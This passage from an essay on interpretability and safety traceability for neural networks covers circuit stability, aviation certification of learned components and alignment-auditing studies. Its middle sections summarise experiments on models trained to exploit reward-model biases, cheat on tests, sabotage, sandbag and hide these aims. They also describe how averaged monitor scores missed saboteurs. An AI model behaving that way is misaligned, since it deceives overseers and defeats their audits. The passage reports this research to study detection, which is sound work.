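The first three rows are for an image network and the last two for GPT-2 small. The certified circuits are clearly smaller. The accuracy figures for images are less impressive than they look because each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 1.00 on crocodiles. On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the full network is right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits can't be an accurate description of what the network does with those pictures.

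The guarantee for images covers one change in a set of 50. For GPT-2, it covers between 8 and 59 changes in a set of 100 prompts. Covering 59 changes requires deleting 99% of the prompts in each run, which leaves the search with one prompt on average.

The components on which the method abstains are also worth studying for hidden conditions. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while the abstained ones responded mostly to things that often appear with watches, such as hands and wrists. Leaving those neurons out gives a cleaner account of how the network recognises watches, but the network still has them and may use them. If every photograph in the set had shown a wrist, the random deletions could not have exposed the coincidence, and the wrist neurons could have been certified too.

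### What a circuit's record would need

When engineers state an assumption, they name a quantity and its limits. Anyone with the Ariane 5 flight path and a note of the limit on horizontal bias could have compared the two. If a certificate allows one change in 50 photographs, a company that moves its system to a new country cannot make the same kind of comparison, because it does not know how many changes to the old photographs the move amounts to.

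When an engineer's assumption fails, the system may fail with it. But when the examples used to identify a circuit no longer represent how the system is used, the network may still give good answers through a different circuit. The risk is that an assessor has approved the system because of a circuit it no longer uses.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their search settings, try several strengths of intervention, and report how much a circuit varies over at least 100 resamplings. They tentatively suggest an average overlap above 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which the average of 0.561 in their own experiments doesn't reach. A record that a later engineer could check would need more than this. For the contract model, it might look like this:

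| Entry | Example | Check before reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour explained | Fills in the corrected price | Does the new use need the same behaviour? |
| Examples used | 500 English sales contracts in four layouts, kept with the record | Do the new contracts use these layouts? |
| Search settings | Method, type of intervention and cut-off, with the results of other choices | Does the same search on new contracts find the same circuit? |
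| Stability | Overlap across resamplings and between layouts | Is the overlap as high on the new contracts? |
| Unstable components | Neurons that some runs included, and what they respond to | Are they more active on the new contracts? |
| Regularities in the data | The correction always came below the old price, and the model failed when testers moved it to the top | Does any new contract give the correction first? |

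The figures are separate for each layout because Wu and colleagues' results suggest that an average over layouts could combine two circuits that have almost nothing in common. The last row is the closest to an engineer's assumption, because someone can check it by reading the new contracts without examining the network's internals. It is also the hardest to fill in. The unstable components and a search of the training data can suggest candidate regularities, which the developers can then break on purpose, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin and the wall. The record should also include the variations that made no difference. Otherwise a later engineer who finds nothing about the currency of the contracts can't tell whether the developers tested other currencies or never thought of them.

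## Audits of models whose purpose was planted

A later engineer could check most entries in such a record by reading the new contracts or repeating the circuit search. An entry about what the circuit is for would be harder to check, because no designer gave the circuit a purpose. Researchers have got around this by training an aim into a model themselves, then asking auditors who don't know the aim to find it. The aim is an intended function, so the researchers can check the auditors' answers against it.

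The best-known test of this kind is the "auditing game" that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

### A model trained to please its scorers

The hidden aim concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers in place of human raters during reinforcement learning. Reward models have biases, and a language model can learn to exploit them instead of helping the user. Developers have seen this in real systems, so it was a realistic aim to plant.

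Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a two-stage training process for the target, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. First, the trainers added invented documents to the model's training text. The documents described a nonexistent University of Oxford study listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as a dislike of answers that tell users to see a doctor. Second, the trainers taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences without revealing why.

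They held back the other five as a test. A model that had only picked up 47 habits should not act on preferences it had seen only in the documents, but a model that was trying to get high scores from reward models should. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training with some changes on Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with public weights. The resulting model acted on the held-back preferences more often after the second stage. This is fairly good evidence of a general aim, although a model that had learned to do whatever the Oxford documents describe would behave the same way.

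### Four teams of auditors

Four research teams investigated the original model without knowing its aim or how Anthropic had trained it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helped, especially as auditors vary in skill.

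The successful teams used searches of the training data, unusual prompts, and sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder's contribution is hard to separate from the data's, because Anthropic had trained it on the invented documents too. Automated auditors later succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the documents and failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that an autoencoder trained on the documents may mainly be a complicated way of searching for incriminating text.

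Sheshadri and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a general-purpose autoencoder that had never processed the documents. One feature was active on the documents and wherever their model acted on a preference, such as by quoting a country's population, adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. But in the original Llama, this feature responds mainly to technical text such as chemistry, so an auditor who looked up its usual meaning might have learned little. The team did not run an auditing game, so nobody knows whether the feature would have helped.

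The success of the unusual prompts depended even more on the particular model. When Marks and colleagues had their model write the user's next message, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the reward model biases, compared with 11.4% when they had it continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour. On the finished Llama copy, both techniques failed almost completely.

### Automated auditors on the same model

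Human auditors can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced them with a language model that could chat with the target, search its training data and examine its internals. A single run found the hidden aim 13% of the time. Runs tended to get stuck on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled the findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Repetition alone could explain much of that gain, since four independent runs with a 13% success rate would succeed at least once 43% of the time.

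The internal tools and the data search were both key to winning. But the researchers had developed the agent on this game, and they warn that this may make the results unrepresentative.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then compared the tools more closely, using a newer Claude model that had no knowledge of the original game. One tool was their own method for turning activations into written descriptions, which had helped explain why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in the wrong language. They trained this method and a new autoencoder on general text that excluded the Oxford documents.

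A report succeeded only if it showed that the model knew of the preferences as a documented fact about reward models, for instance by naming the Oxford study. A list of odd behaviours was not enough.

The written descriptions let auditors meet this standard without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably done. They also helped auditors who could search all the training data. The autoencoder didn't reliably help either group. It had features for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

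Auditors who could search only text from the first stage of training did better than those who could search all the training text. The auditing model tended to search the later stages first, apparently on the assumption that misconduct comes from there. When it had only the early text, it searched for something like "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the descriptions gave no further help.

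The descriptions have weaknesses as an auditing tool. When the team applied the method to a later layer of the network, the descriptions mentioned individual preferences but not reward models. The team had also changed the earlier study's marking rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. The change seems fair, because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it favours tools that supply it.

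### Fifty-six models

Testing auditing tools on one model with one aim gives limited evidence of how well they work. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some models flattered every user, some cheated on programming tests, and some quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. The researchers also trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest.

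The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, and ended every attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten described the planted behaviour.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus machine-written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus machine-written conversations in which the model plays the user | 53.2% |
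| Chat, plus machine-written openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all use a second language model to write many varied inputs. When the auditor had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Steering towards honesty made the results worse because the steered models often gave false confessions of misconduct, which the auditor then investigated.

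The value of the five internal tools, which included sparse autoencoders and honesty steering, depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| Behaviour learned from | Training against confession | Average change from adding an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | About 0 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

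Tools that use a model's internals sometimes helped the auditor. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the auditor identified this in one of 16 attempts. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised the number to eight, because its features pointed the auditor towards government and regulation. Adding activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. But with two of the machine-written prompting tools, which did not use the model's internals, the auditor succeeded in 15.

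The auditor could also fail when it had good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor responded with general questions about coding and puzzles and never tested for cheating. Some of the weakness of internal tools may therefore be due to the auditor, and a more capable auditor might use them better.

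On these models, well-organised questioning worked better on average than the internal tools. AuditBench doesn't show how either compares with reading the training data, because none of its auditors could read that data. In the game with the Oxford documents, searching the training data was very effective when the auditor looked in the right part.

### What a successful audit recovers

Barez and colleagues observe that people specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns. The trainers in these experiments specified both, so an auditor who reports that the model is trying to please reward models has identified something people meant it to do. Of the results researchers have been able to score, this comes closest to recovering intent.

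Success in AuditBench means less than success in the original game, because an auditor can succeed by describing a behaviour, such as "it flatters users", without giving a reason for it. In the original game, the reports about the Oxford study had to connect many odd behaviours to a single cause, which is closer to the intent in a design rationale.

Even a winning report leaves out why the trainers planted the aim. They wanted a realistic test for auditors, a reason found in their paper but not in the model. An auditor with the finished model also could not discover which alternatives the trainers had rejected. Sheshadri and colleagues first tried training their Llama copy only on examples of high-scoring answers, then switched to pairs of high- and low-scoring answers because the first version was worse at extending the aim to new preferences.

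Internal tools may also help to remove an objective once someone has found it. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand, in each of two models. Suppressing the matching features reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero. But the researchers found those features using transcripts in which the models were already pursuing the objectives, so the experiment tested whether the tools could control a known objective more than whether they could discover an unknown one.

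### Auditors who know that something is there

An auditor in AuditBench knows that the model has a planted behaviour and is not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, whereas an auditor of a real model has to consider that there may be nothing to find. Suppose an auditor detects 90% of hidden aims and wrongly accuses 10% of innocent models. If three in five models have a hidden aim, 93% of the accusations are correct, but if only one in 100 does, about 8% are correct.

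Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included benign models partly for this reason. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and used two benign versions for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts per audit, and a human auditor had two hours to classify all five models, which he did correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50%, though not at zero, for each benign model.

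The agent's own scores and summary reports identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but averaging the scores over thousands of transcripts hid the evidence. The human auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

The saboteurs were not trained to conceal their behaviour, which Treutlein and colleagues regard as the main limitation of the study. Concealed behaviour can be much harder to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the red team trained some of five models to underperform deliberately under certain conditions, and the auditors could not reliably tell which ones.

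### Aims that nobody planted

Planted aims may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. Researchers usually plant an aim by fine-tuning the model on data about little besides that aim, which can leave unusually clear traces in its activations. ChatGPT's liking for goblins, by contrast, did not come from such training and grew over several generations of models.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They gave small models of about a billion weights one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. This produced 61 models. They then trained 96 more to imitate either these models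 or models that were only instructed to show the quirk.

An auditor using activation oracles recovered the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models and 16.3% in those that had imitated them. One of the seven training methods repeated part of a model's original training with the quirk mixed into the data, which is closer to how an unplanned habit might arise. The auditor's average success rate on these models was only 10.8%, and other internal tools also usually did poorly on them. The strongest results generally required comparing the model with another version of it, such as the one from before the quirk, and many leading models have no natural version to compare against.

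These quirks are much simpler than a hidden aim, and even the most realistic method changed only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier stages to be even harder to detect, but they did not test this. Their results show that a tool's success on one planted model is weak evidence of how well it will work on another, let alone on a model with an unplanned aim.

A more direct test uses behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in language models and then edits the prompt to see what changes it. The results of these edits provide right answers for checking auditors' predictions. Auditors with tools for reading activations predicted the results no better than auditors who only read the transcript.

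That is a serious problem for the claim that internal tools explain ordinary behaviour better than reading does. The implications for recovering a model's purpose are less clear, because the test concerns which parts of a prompt affect an answer, and a model's aim may not depend on any one prompt. Internal tools have also helped explain unplanned behaviours, such as the language switching in Claude Opus 4.6 and emergent misalignment, where they identified persona features behind the behaviour. In both cases, researchers at the company that developed the model already had a strange behaviour to explain.

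Outside auditors rarely have the same access. Without the training data, they cannot search for something like the Oxford documents. The written descriptions can partly make up for missing data, but they require the model's activations, which most companies do not share for their leading models. The three best prompting tools in AuditBench need more control than an ordinary chat window allows, because they involve bypassing the chat format, having the model write the user's message, or writing the beginning of the model's answer. On the models with the best-concealed behaviours, none of the tools beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

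## Filling the links of a safety trace

The auditors in those experiments had to search for an aim because the trainers hid it from them. In ordinary safety work, the developer writes the aim down for assessors to read, and the hard part is connecting it to the finished system. In conventional software, low-level requirements and commented source code make that connection. Aravantinos and Diehl tried to work out what could do the same for a trained network.

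Such links measurably help engineers when they can read what the links lead to. In *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), the proceedings of a research workshop, Patrick Mäder describes an experiment in which 71 people repeated real programming tasks on two existing projects, half of the tasks with traces and half without. With traces, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

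### Data and settings in place of low-level requirements

A low-level requirement holds everything a programmer needs to write the code. By analogy, Aravantinos and Diehl identified three things the training software needs to produce the network: the training dataset, the architecture, and what they call the learning configuration. The learning configuration covers whatever else affects training, such as the loss, step size, random seeds, and software and hardware versions. Together, the three should determine the trained network uniquely.

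A developer who stored all of the substitute could rebuild the network exactly, but would not have a description of what each part should do, which a low-level requirement provides for a piece of code. For example, a developer could use stored seeds to reproduce a modular-addition network that uses frequency 14 and still not know what frequency 14 is for.

The source code also splits in two. Engineers still write the code that arranges the layers, but the training software fills in the weights, which are values in memory. Validation and test sets replace high-level tests, though nobody expects a network to pass every case. There are no low-level tests because there are no low-level requirements to test against.

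Some of the new links are simple. A project should record which dataset version produced which weights, and Aravantinos and Diehl note that engineers easily lose track of this.

### The domain coverage model

Linking a requirement to the data is harder. For example, one requirement is that a function "shall recognize obstacles in urban context". Every photograph in the dataset shows a town, so they all get the same link, which gives no reason for including any particular one.

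Aravantinos and Diehl therefore add a document between the requirement and the photographs, the domain coverage model, which divides the domain into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Engineers trace each photograph to a part and each part to the requirement. The division is too coarse to justify anything if a great many photographs trace to one part, and too fine for the dataset to cover if hardly any do. Engineers may discover the right level of detail only after collecting some data, so they can write or revise the model late, provided that everything is consistent at the end. Writing it can also expose misunderstandings, for example over whether a motorway inside the city limits counts as urban.

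In the CoinRun experiments, a coverage model that divided the levels by the coin's position would have put every training level in one part and left the others empty. The developers would have seen this gap before the agent first ran past a coin. But a coverage model exposes gaps only along the divisions its author chose, so someone would have had to think of the coin's position as something that could vary.

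One of the paper's anonymous reviewers raised a different objection, that the model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet the requirement. The reviewer is right, because a hundred photographs of roundabouts in the training set do not show that the network learned to handle roundabouts. Developers can partly fix this by dividing the test set the same way and reporting results for each part.

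### Tracing each version to the one before

Engineers arrive at a network's architecture and learning configuration by trial and error. Conventional traceability ignores this history because only the final state has to be coherent. Aravantinos and Diehl argue for including it for neural networks because nobody can justify the final state by reading it. In their view, people who can't understand the artifacts should at least be able to understand the engineers' decisions.

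In the proposed safety trace, every version would link to the version it improved on. The link records the justification for the change and both versions' scores on one metric, which the team chooses to suit the function. A pedestrian detector's metric, for example, might penalize mistaking a pedestrian for a car but not mistaking a car for a pedestrian. If the team changes the metric, it has to recheck the whole chain.

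Suppose an engineer adds a layer to a pedestrian detector and the share of missed pedestrians falls from 4% to 3%. The earlier version is a rejected alternative in the full sense, because a person compared two designs and dropped one for a stated reason. But the record of that choice does not show whether 3% is good enough or why the extra layer helped.

Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could also cheat by delivering only the last version and claiming to have got it right the first time. To prevent this, they consider requiring every project to start from a catalogue of simple networks and add one layer at a time. But some networks improve only after many layers are added, and the intermediate versions all look equally bad. A full history may also reveal trade secrets.

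The gap is bigger for language models. Aravantinos and Diehl consider only supervised learning on a fixed dataset, where every training example comes with the right answer. They concede that if developers first train a network on another task, that training is not traceable in their sense because it has no connection to the final function. A chat assistant's long first phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next word, is a step of this kind.

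### Where a link should end

A more direct scheme, possible in principle, is for the training software to compute which examples most influenced a given weight and link the two automatically. Aravantinos and Diehl rejected this because nobody could interpret the role of a single neuron. A reviewer at the end of the project would find a list of photographs linked to a weight and be unable to make sense of either.

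Borg, Englund and Durán had raised the question a year earlier, in the proceedings edited by Antoniol and colleagues. If a requirement to stop for pedestrians leads to a neural network, should the link continue to particular parts of the network or to training examples, such as a million pictures of people crossing roads? They saw three possible endpoints: a human-interpretable model of the network, the training examples, or a "safety cage" around a component that stays opaque. The cage might be a conventional program that slows the car whenever the network's output looks implausible.

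Later research has removed the original reason for rejecting links between weights and data. When Chen, Luo and Pan linked an induction head to training texts, a reviewer could have understood both the head and the texts. Aravantinos and Diehl's conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. The link does not justify the head, because the head would have formed without those texts.

Links to data work better for the last stages of training. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, the behaviour depended on a few thousand examples that someone had assembled for a purpose. That is much closer to the relation between a requirement and the code that fulfils it. So a developer who can make only some data links should start with fine-tuning sets and reward signals.

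For modular addition, a link can end inside the network, and an assessor could follow one down to the 44 neurons of frequency 14. In a language model, such a link would depend on the analyst's search settings and might not hold after retraining. The cage avoids these problems, but it does not explain the network, and a designer can build one only where a simple program can recognise a dangerous output.

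### What the rules ask of learned components

Aviation regulators have written this down most fully. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *Concept Paper* sets out objectives for companies seeking approval for systems that contain machine learning. Its central idea is learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the result meets its requirements and works on new data.

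The agency's version of the coverage model has two levels. The operational domain lists the conditions in which the whole system must work. The operational design domain lists the conditions for the learned component in more detail, with additional parameters such as the brightness of the camera image or the blur from vibration. Developers must trace the component's parameters to the system's where they correspond. They can then see where the ranges differ, for example if the component accepts a narrower range of weather than the aircraft does. The Ariane 5 project could not have made this comparison, because it had left the trajectory out of the requirements.

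EASA suggests checking the data by dividing the input space into boxes, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and counting the examples in each. A camera system that distinguishes four levels of brightness, three of rain and five kinds of runway would need 60 boxes, and a fourth parameter with four ranges would raise that to 240. The method suits parameters that someone can list. EASA concedes that no one can list every possible background in an image, and that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work.

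Two further sets of objectives correspond to practices in conventional software. Developers must be able to trace each piece of data from its source through every processing step. They must also treat the derived requirements that arise from the learning process much as DO-178C treats those that programmers add.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that EASA sets objectives but gives little guidance on how to get from operational assumptions to a network or how to keep the steps traceable.

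The industry standard is still unfinished. A committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards, has worked on it since 2019 as ARP6983/ED-324. The committee's slides for the US regulator, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the problem much as Aravantinos and Diehl did. The machine-produced low-level design is "not directly traceable to functional needs". To address this, the draft sets requirements for performance, data quality and process, and restricts use. It covers only supervised models that stop learning before deployment, and only software at level C or below on a scale from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E.

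In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and a separate report on reinforcement learning for mid-2027. EASA's objectives also leave reinforcement learning for later, and the agency will not at first accept learned components at levels A and B. In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, similarly covers safety requirements for AI components, controls on datasets and an argument that the result is safe.

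Under the aviation documents, a company could submit a circuit to support its explanation of a component, but it would still need the links through data and tests. EASA says developers and certification authorities need explanations for several reasons, including to establish causal relationships between a model's input and output and to find the limits of what the model can do. A well-tested circuit would be useful evidence for both. But the objectives that call for tracing concern the parameters of the domain and the history of the data, and they do not require a link to a part of the network. The committee's draft likewise treats safety in machine learning as a matter of performance at agreed thresholds.

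### Intent on record for chat assistants

These aviation documents don't cover assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because their developers use reinforcement learning. But the developers have published long specifications of how the assistants should behave, and pedestrian detectors often have no such specification. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024, with commentary on the reasons for many of its rules. Anthropic rewrote its constitution for Claude in January 2026 to explain its reasons more fully.

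These documents are design rationale in the ordinary sense, because people decided what the model should do, wrote down why, and can answer questions about it. An assessor can look up whether an invented birthday is a fault instead of inferring the developer's wishes from a grading scheme. But the documents are high-level requirements that cover only the model's outward conduct, and Anthropic warns that its training methods are imperfect and that Claude may not match the document in every respect.

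Safety engineers connect requirements to evidence with a safety case, a structured argument that each safety goal has been met. Sahar Kokaly explains, in the proceedings from Antoniol and colleagues, that engineers working on car software refine safety goals step by step into requirements on software and hardware, then link each requirement to evidence such as test results, analyses or expert opinion. Because these kinds of evidence can be very different, a safety case should state which kind supports each link.

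### One requirement from intent to test

For the requirement "say so when you do not know", the evidence for the links comes from several companies' models, so the trace below is a template and does not describe any single product.

The written intent is in the first Model Spec, which ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The Spec is public, so this link is documented.

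**The reward.** The ranking orders the outcomes but doesn't specify how much better one is than another. Ignoring hedged answers, the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, it should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. A model that is 60% sure therefore expects to gain 0.2 points by answering under the first penalty and to lose 1 point under the second. Both penalties are consistent with the ranking, but they produce assistants that differ greatly in how readily they answer.

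The size of the penalty is therefore a derived requirement, like the requirement for five pressure readings before a cabin warning. An assessor needs to know why that size was chosen, because a threshold that suits a quiz would be unsafe for questions about drug doses. The public specifications give no number, so this link in the trace is documented only if the company keeps its own record.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names switch off a default refusal to answer. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by intervening on the model, so there is experimental evidence that the circuit affects the answers on the prompts they tested. The claim that the training reward produced the circuit is conjecture. Training copies of one model under different penalties would test it, but nobody has published such an experiment.

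**The data and the test.** Someone writing a coverage model from the requirement alone might divide questions by subject, such as history, medicine or sport. The circuit suggests dividing them by whether the name is familiar and whether the model has the fact. The dangerous questions join a familiar name to a fact the model lacks. One crude way to find them is to ask each question several times and see whether the answers differ, as Kalai and colleagues did when they got three different birthdays.

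Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model on 100 questions of each kind. The figures are invented:

| Kind of question | Right response | Errors, old version | Errors, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar name, fact known | Answer | 10 | 4 |
| Familiar name, fact unknown | Decline | 30 | 42 |
| Unfamiliar name, fact known | Answer | 20 | 8 |
| Unfamiliar name, fact unknown | Decline | 20 | 14 |
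| All questions | | 20% | 17% |

The new version passes under Aravantinos and Diehl's scheme, which uses a single metric, because it makes fewer errors overall. But it invents more facts about famous people, which is what the requirement should prevent. The separate scores for each part of the coverage model show this problem. The circuit belongs in the trace here because it helped the developer decide where to look, and the test result would still hold if the account of the circuit turned out to be wrong.

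| Link | What fills it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose to requirement | Published specification with reasons | Documented |
| Requirement to penalty | The developer's choice of penalty and the reason for it | Documented if the company keeps the record |
| Penalty to circuit | An argument from incentives | Conjectured |
| Training data to circuit | The guess that some examples rewarded declining | Conjectured |
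| Circuit to answers | Interventions on chosen prompts | Tested by experiment, for those prompts |
| Answers to requirement | Test scores for each kind of question | Tested, for the kinds listed |

The chain breaks between what the developers chose and what formed in the network. The requirement and the test, at either end of the chain, can still support a safety case because the test directly measures whether the requirement is met.

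The trace also has to be kept up to date from one version to the next. Kokaly proposes noting on each link which changes should affect it, so that engineers need not redo the whole case after every change. If the developer added a new penalty, they would have to recheck every link below it. New fine-tuning examples would not affect the first two links, but the developer would have to re-examine the circuit and rerun the test. Correcting a spelling mistake in the specification would not affect any link.

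### Substitutes for each element

The elements of a design rationale can be sorted the same way. Intent, alternatives and assumptions each need to be divided between what the developers chose and what training determined, because only the developers' choices leave records.

| Element | Best substitute | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Intent for the whole model | Behaviour specification with reasons | Strong, since people wrote it for that purpose |
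| Intent for a part | Circuit description, tested by intervention | Good on what the part does, silent on what anyone wanted from it |
| Why a part formed | Derivation from the objective, or training runs that prevent the part from forming | Strong in small networks, mostly conjecture in language models |
| Alternatives the developers rejected | Chain of versions with scores and reasons | Strong if complete, but easy to trim |
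| Alternatives training could have produced | Copies retrained from other seeds | Good in small networks, too expensive for the largest models |
| Assumptions about the surroundings | Coverage model or operational design domain | Strong for the conditions someone listed, nothing for the rest |
| Conditions on a circuit explanation | Repeated searches on changed examples | Partial, covering a limited number of changes |
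| Source of a learned habit | Records of fine-tuning data and rewards | Good for late training, weak for the first phase |

### Causal evidence against records and tests

Researchers disagree about how much weight circuits should carry in such a case. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Interpretability as Alignment* that auditors, certifiers and insurers need evidence about causes inside the model, which behavioural tests can't supply. A model may give acceptable answers for unacceptable reasons. They want developers to plan for inspection from the start by building models from separable modules with sparse connections and keeping permanent logs that attribute each decision to a circuit. An auditor could then check, for instance, that a circuit for detecting bias activates properly for every demographic group.

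The case against testing alone is sound. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs made no attempt to hide, yet averaging scores still failed to detect two of the three. The positive proposal has much weaker support. Sengupta and colleagues report no experiment, and they acknowledge that several explanations may fit the same behaviour and that the tools do not yet scale to the largest models. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which persuasive accounts that fail under scrutiny give an audit false confidence. Their comparison of methods rates the scalability of interpretability as medium and that of training on human feedback as low, although they write in the text that people prefer such behavioural methods because they scale.

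Their example also shows the limits of a causal finding. If a bias-detecting circuit activates for every group, the auditor learns that the circuit works as described. Whether the model then treats people fairly depends on how the rest of the network uses the signal, and testing the model's decisions would measure fairness directly.

Aravantinos and Diehl propose documenting the engineers' decisions instead, and the aviation committee proposes setting thresholds and measuring performance. Developers can already do both, and together the records and test results can reveal a forgotten requirement reasonably well. They do not replace the backward check from code to requirement, because a record of what the engineers intended does not show what else the network learned.

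Circuits are the only candidate for the backward check, because a hidden function would have to be somewhere in the network. But the check needs an inventory of the network's parts. For now, that makes it workable for a network that adds two numbers but not for a chat assistant, because even the best attribution graphs leave much of a model's computation unexplained. Finding no unwanted function in the explained part does not show that the network has none.

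An experiment modeled on Mäder's could settle part of the argument. Two groups of engineers would try to repair the same known fault in the same language model. Both would have the specification, training records and test results, but only one would also have the relevant circuits. The experimenters would count how many engineers in each group repaired the fault without causing a new one. The group with the circuits might not do better, since Karvonen and colleagues' auditors predicted a model's answers no better with internal tools than by reading the transcript.
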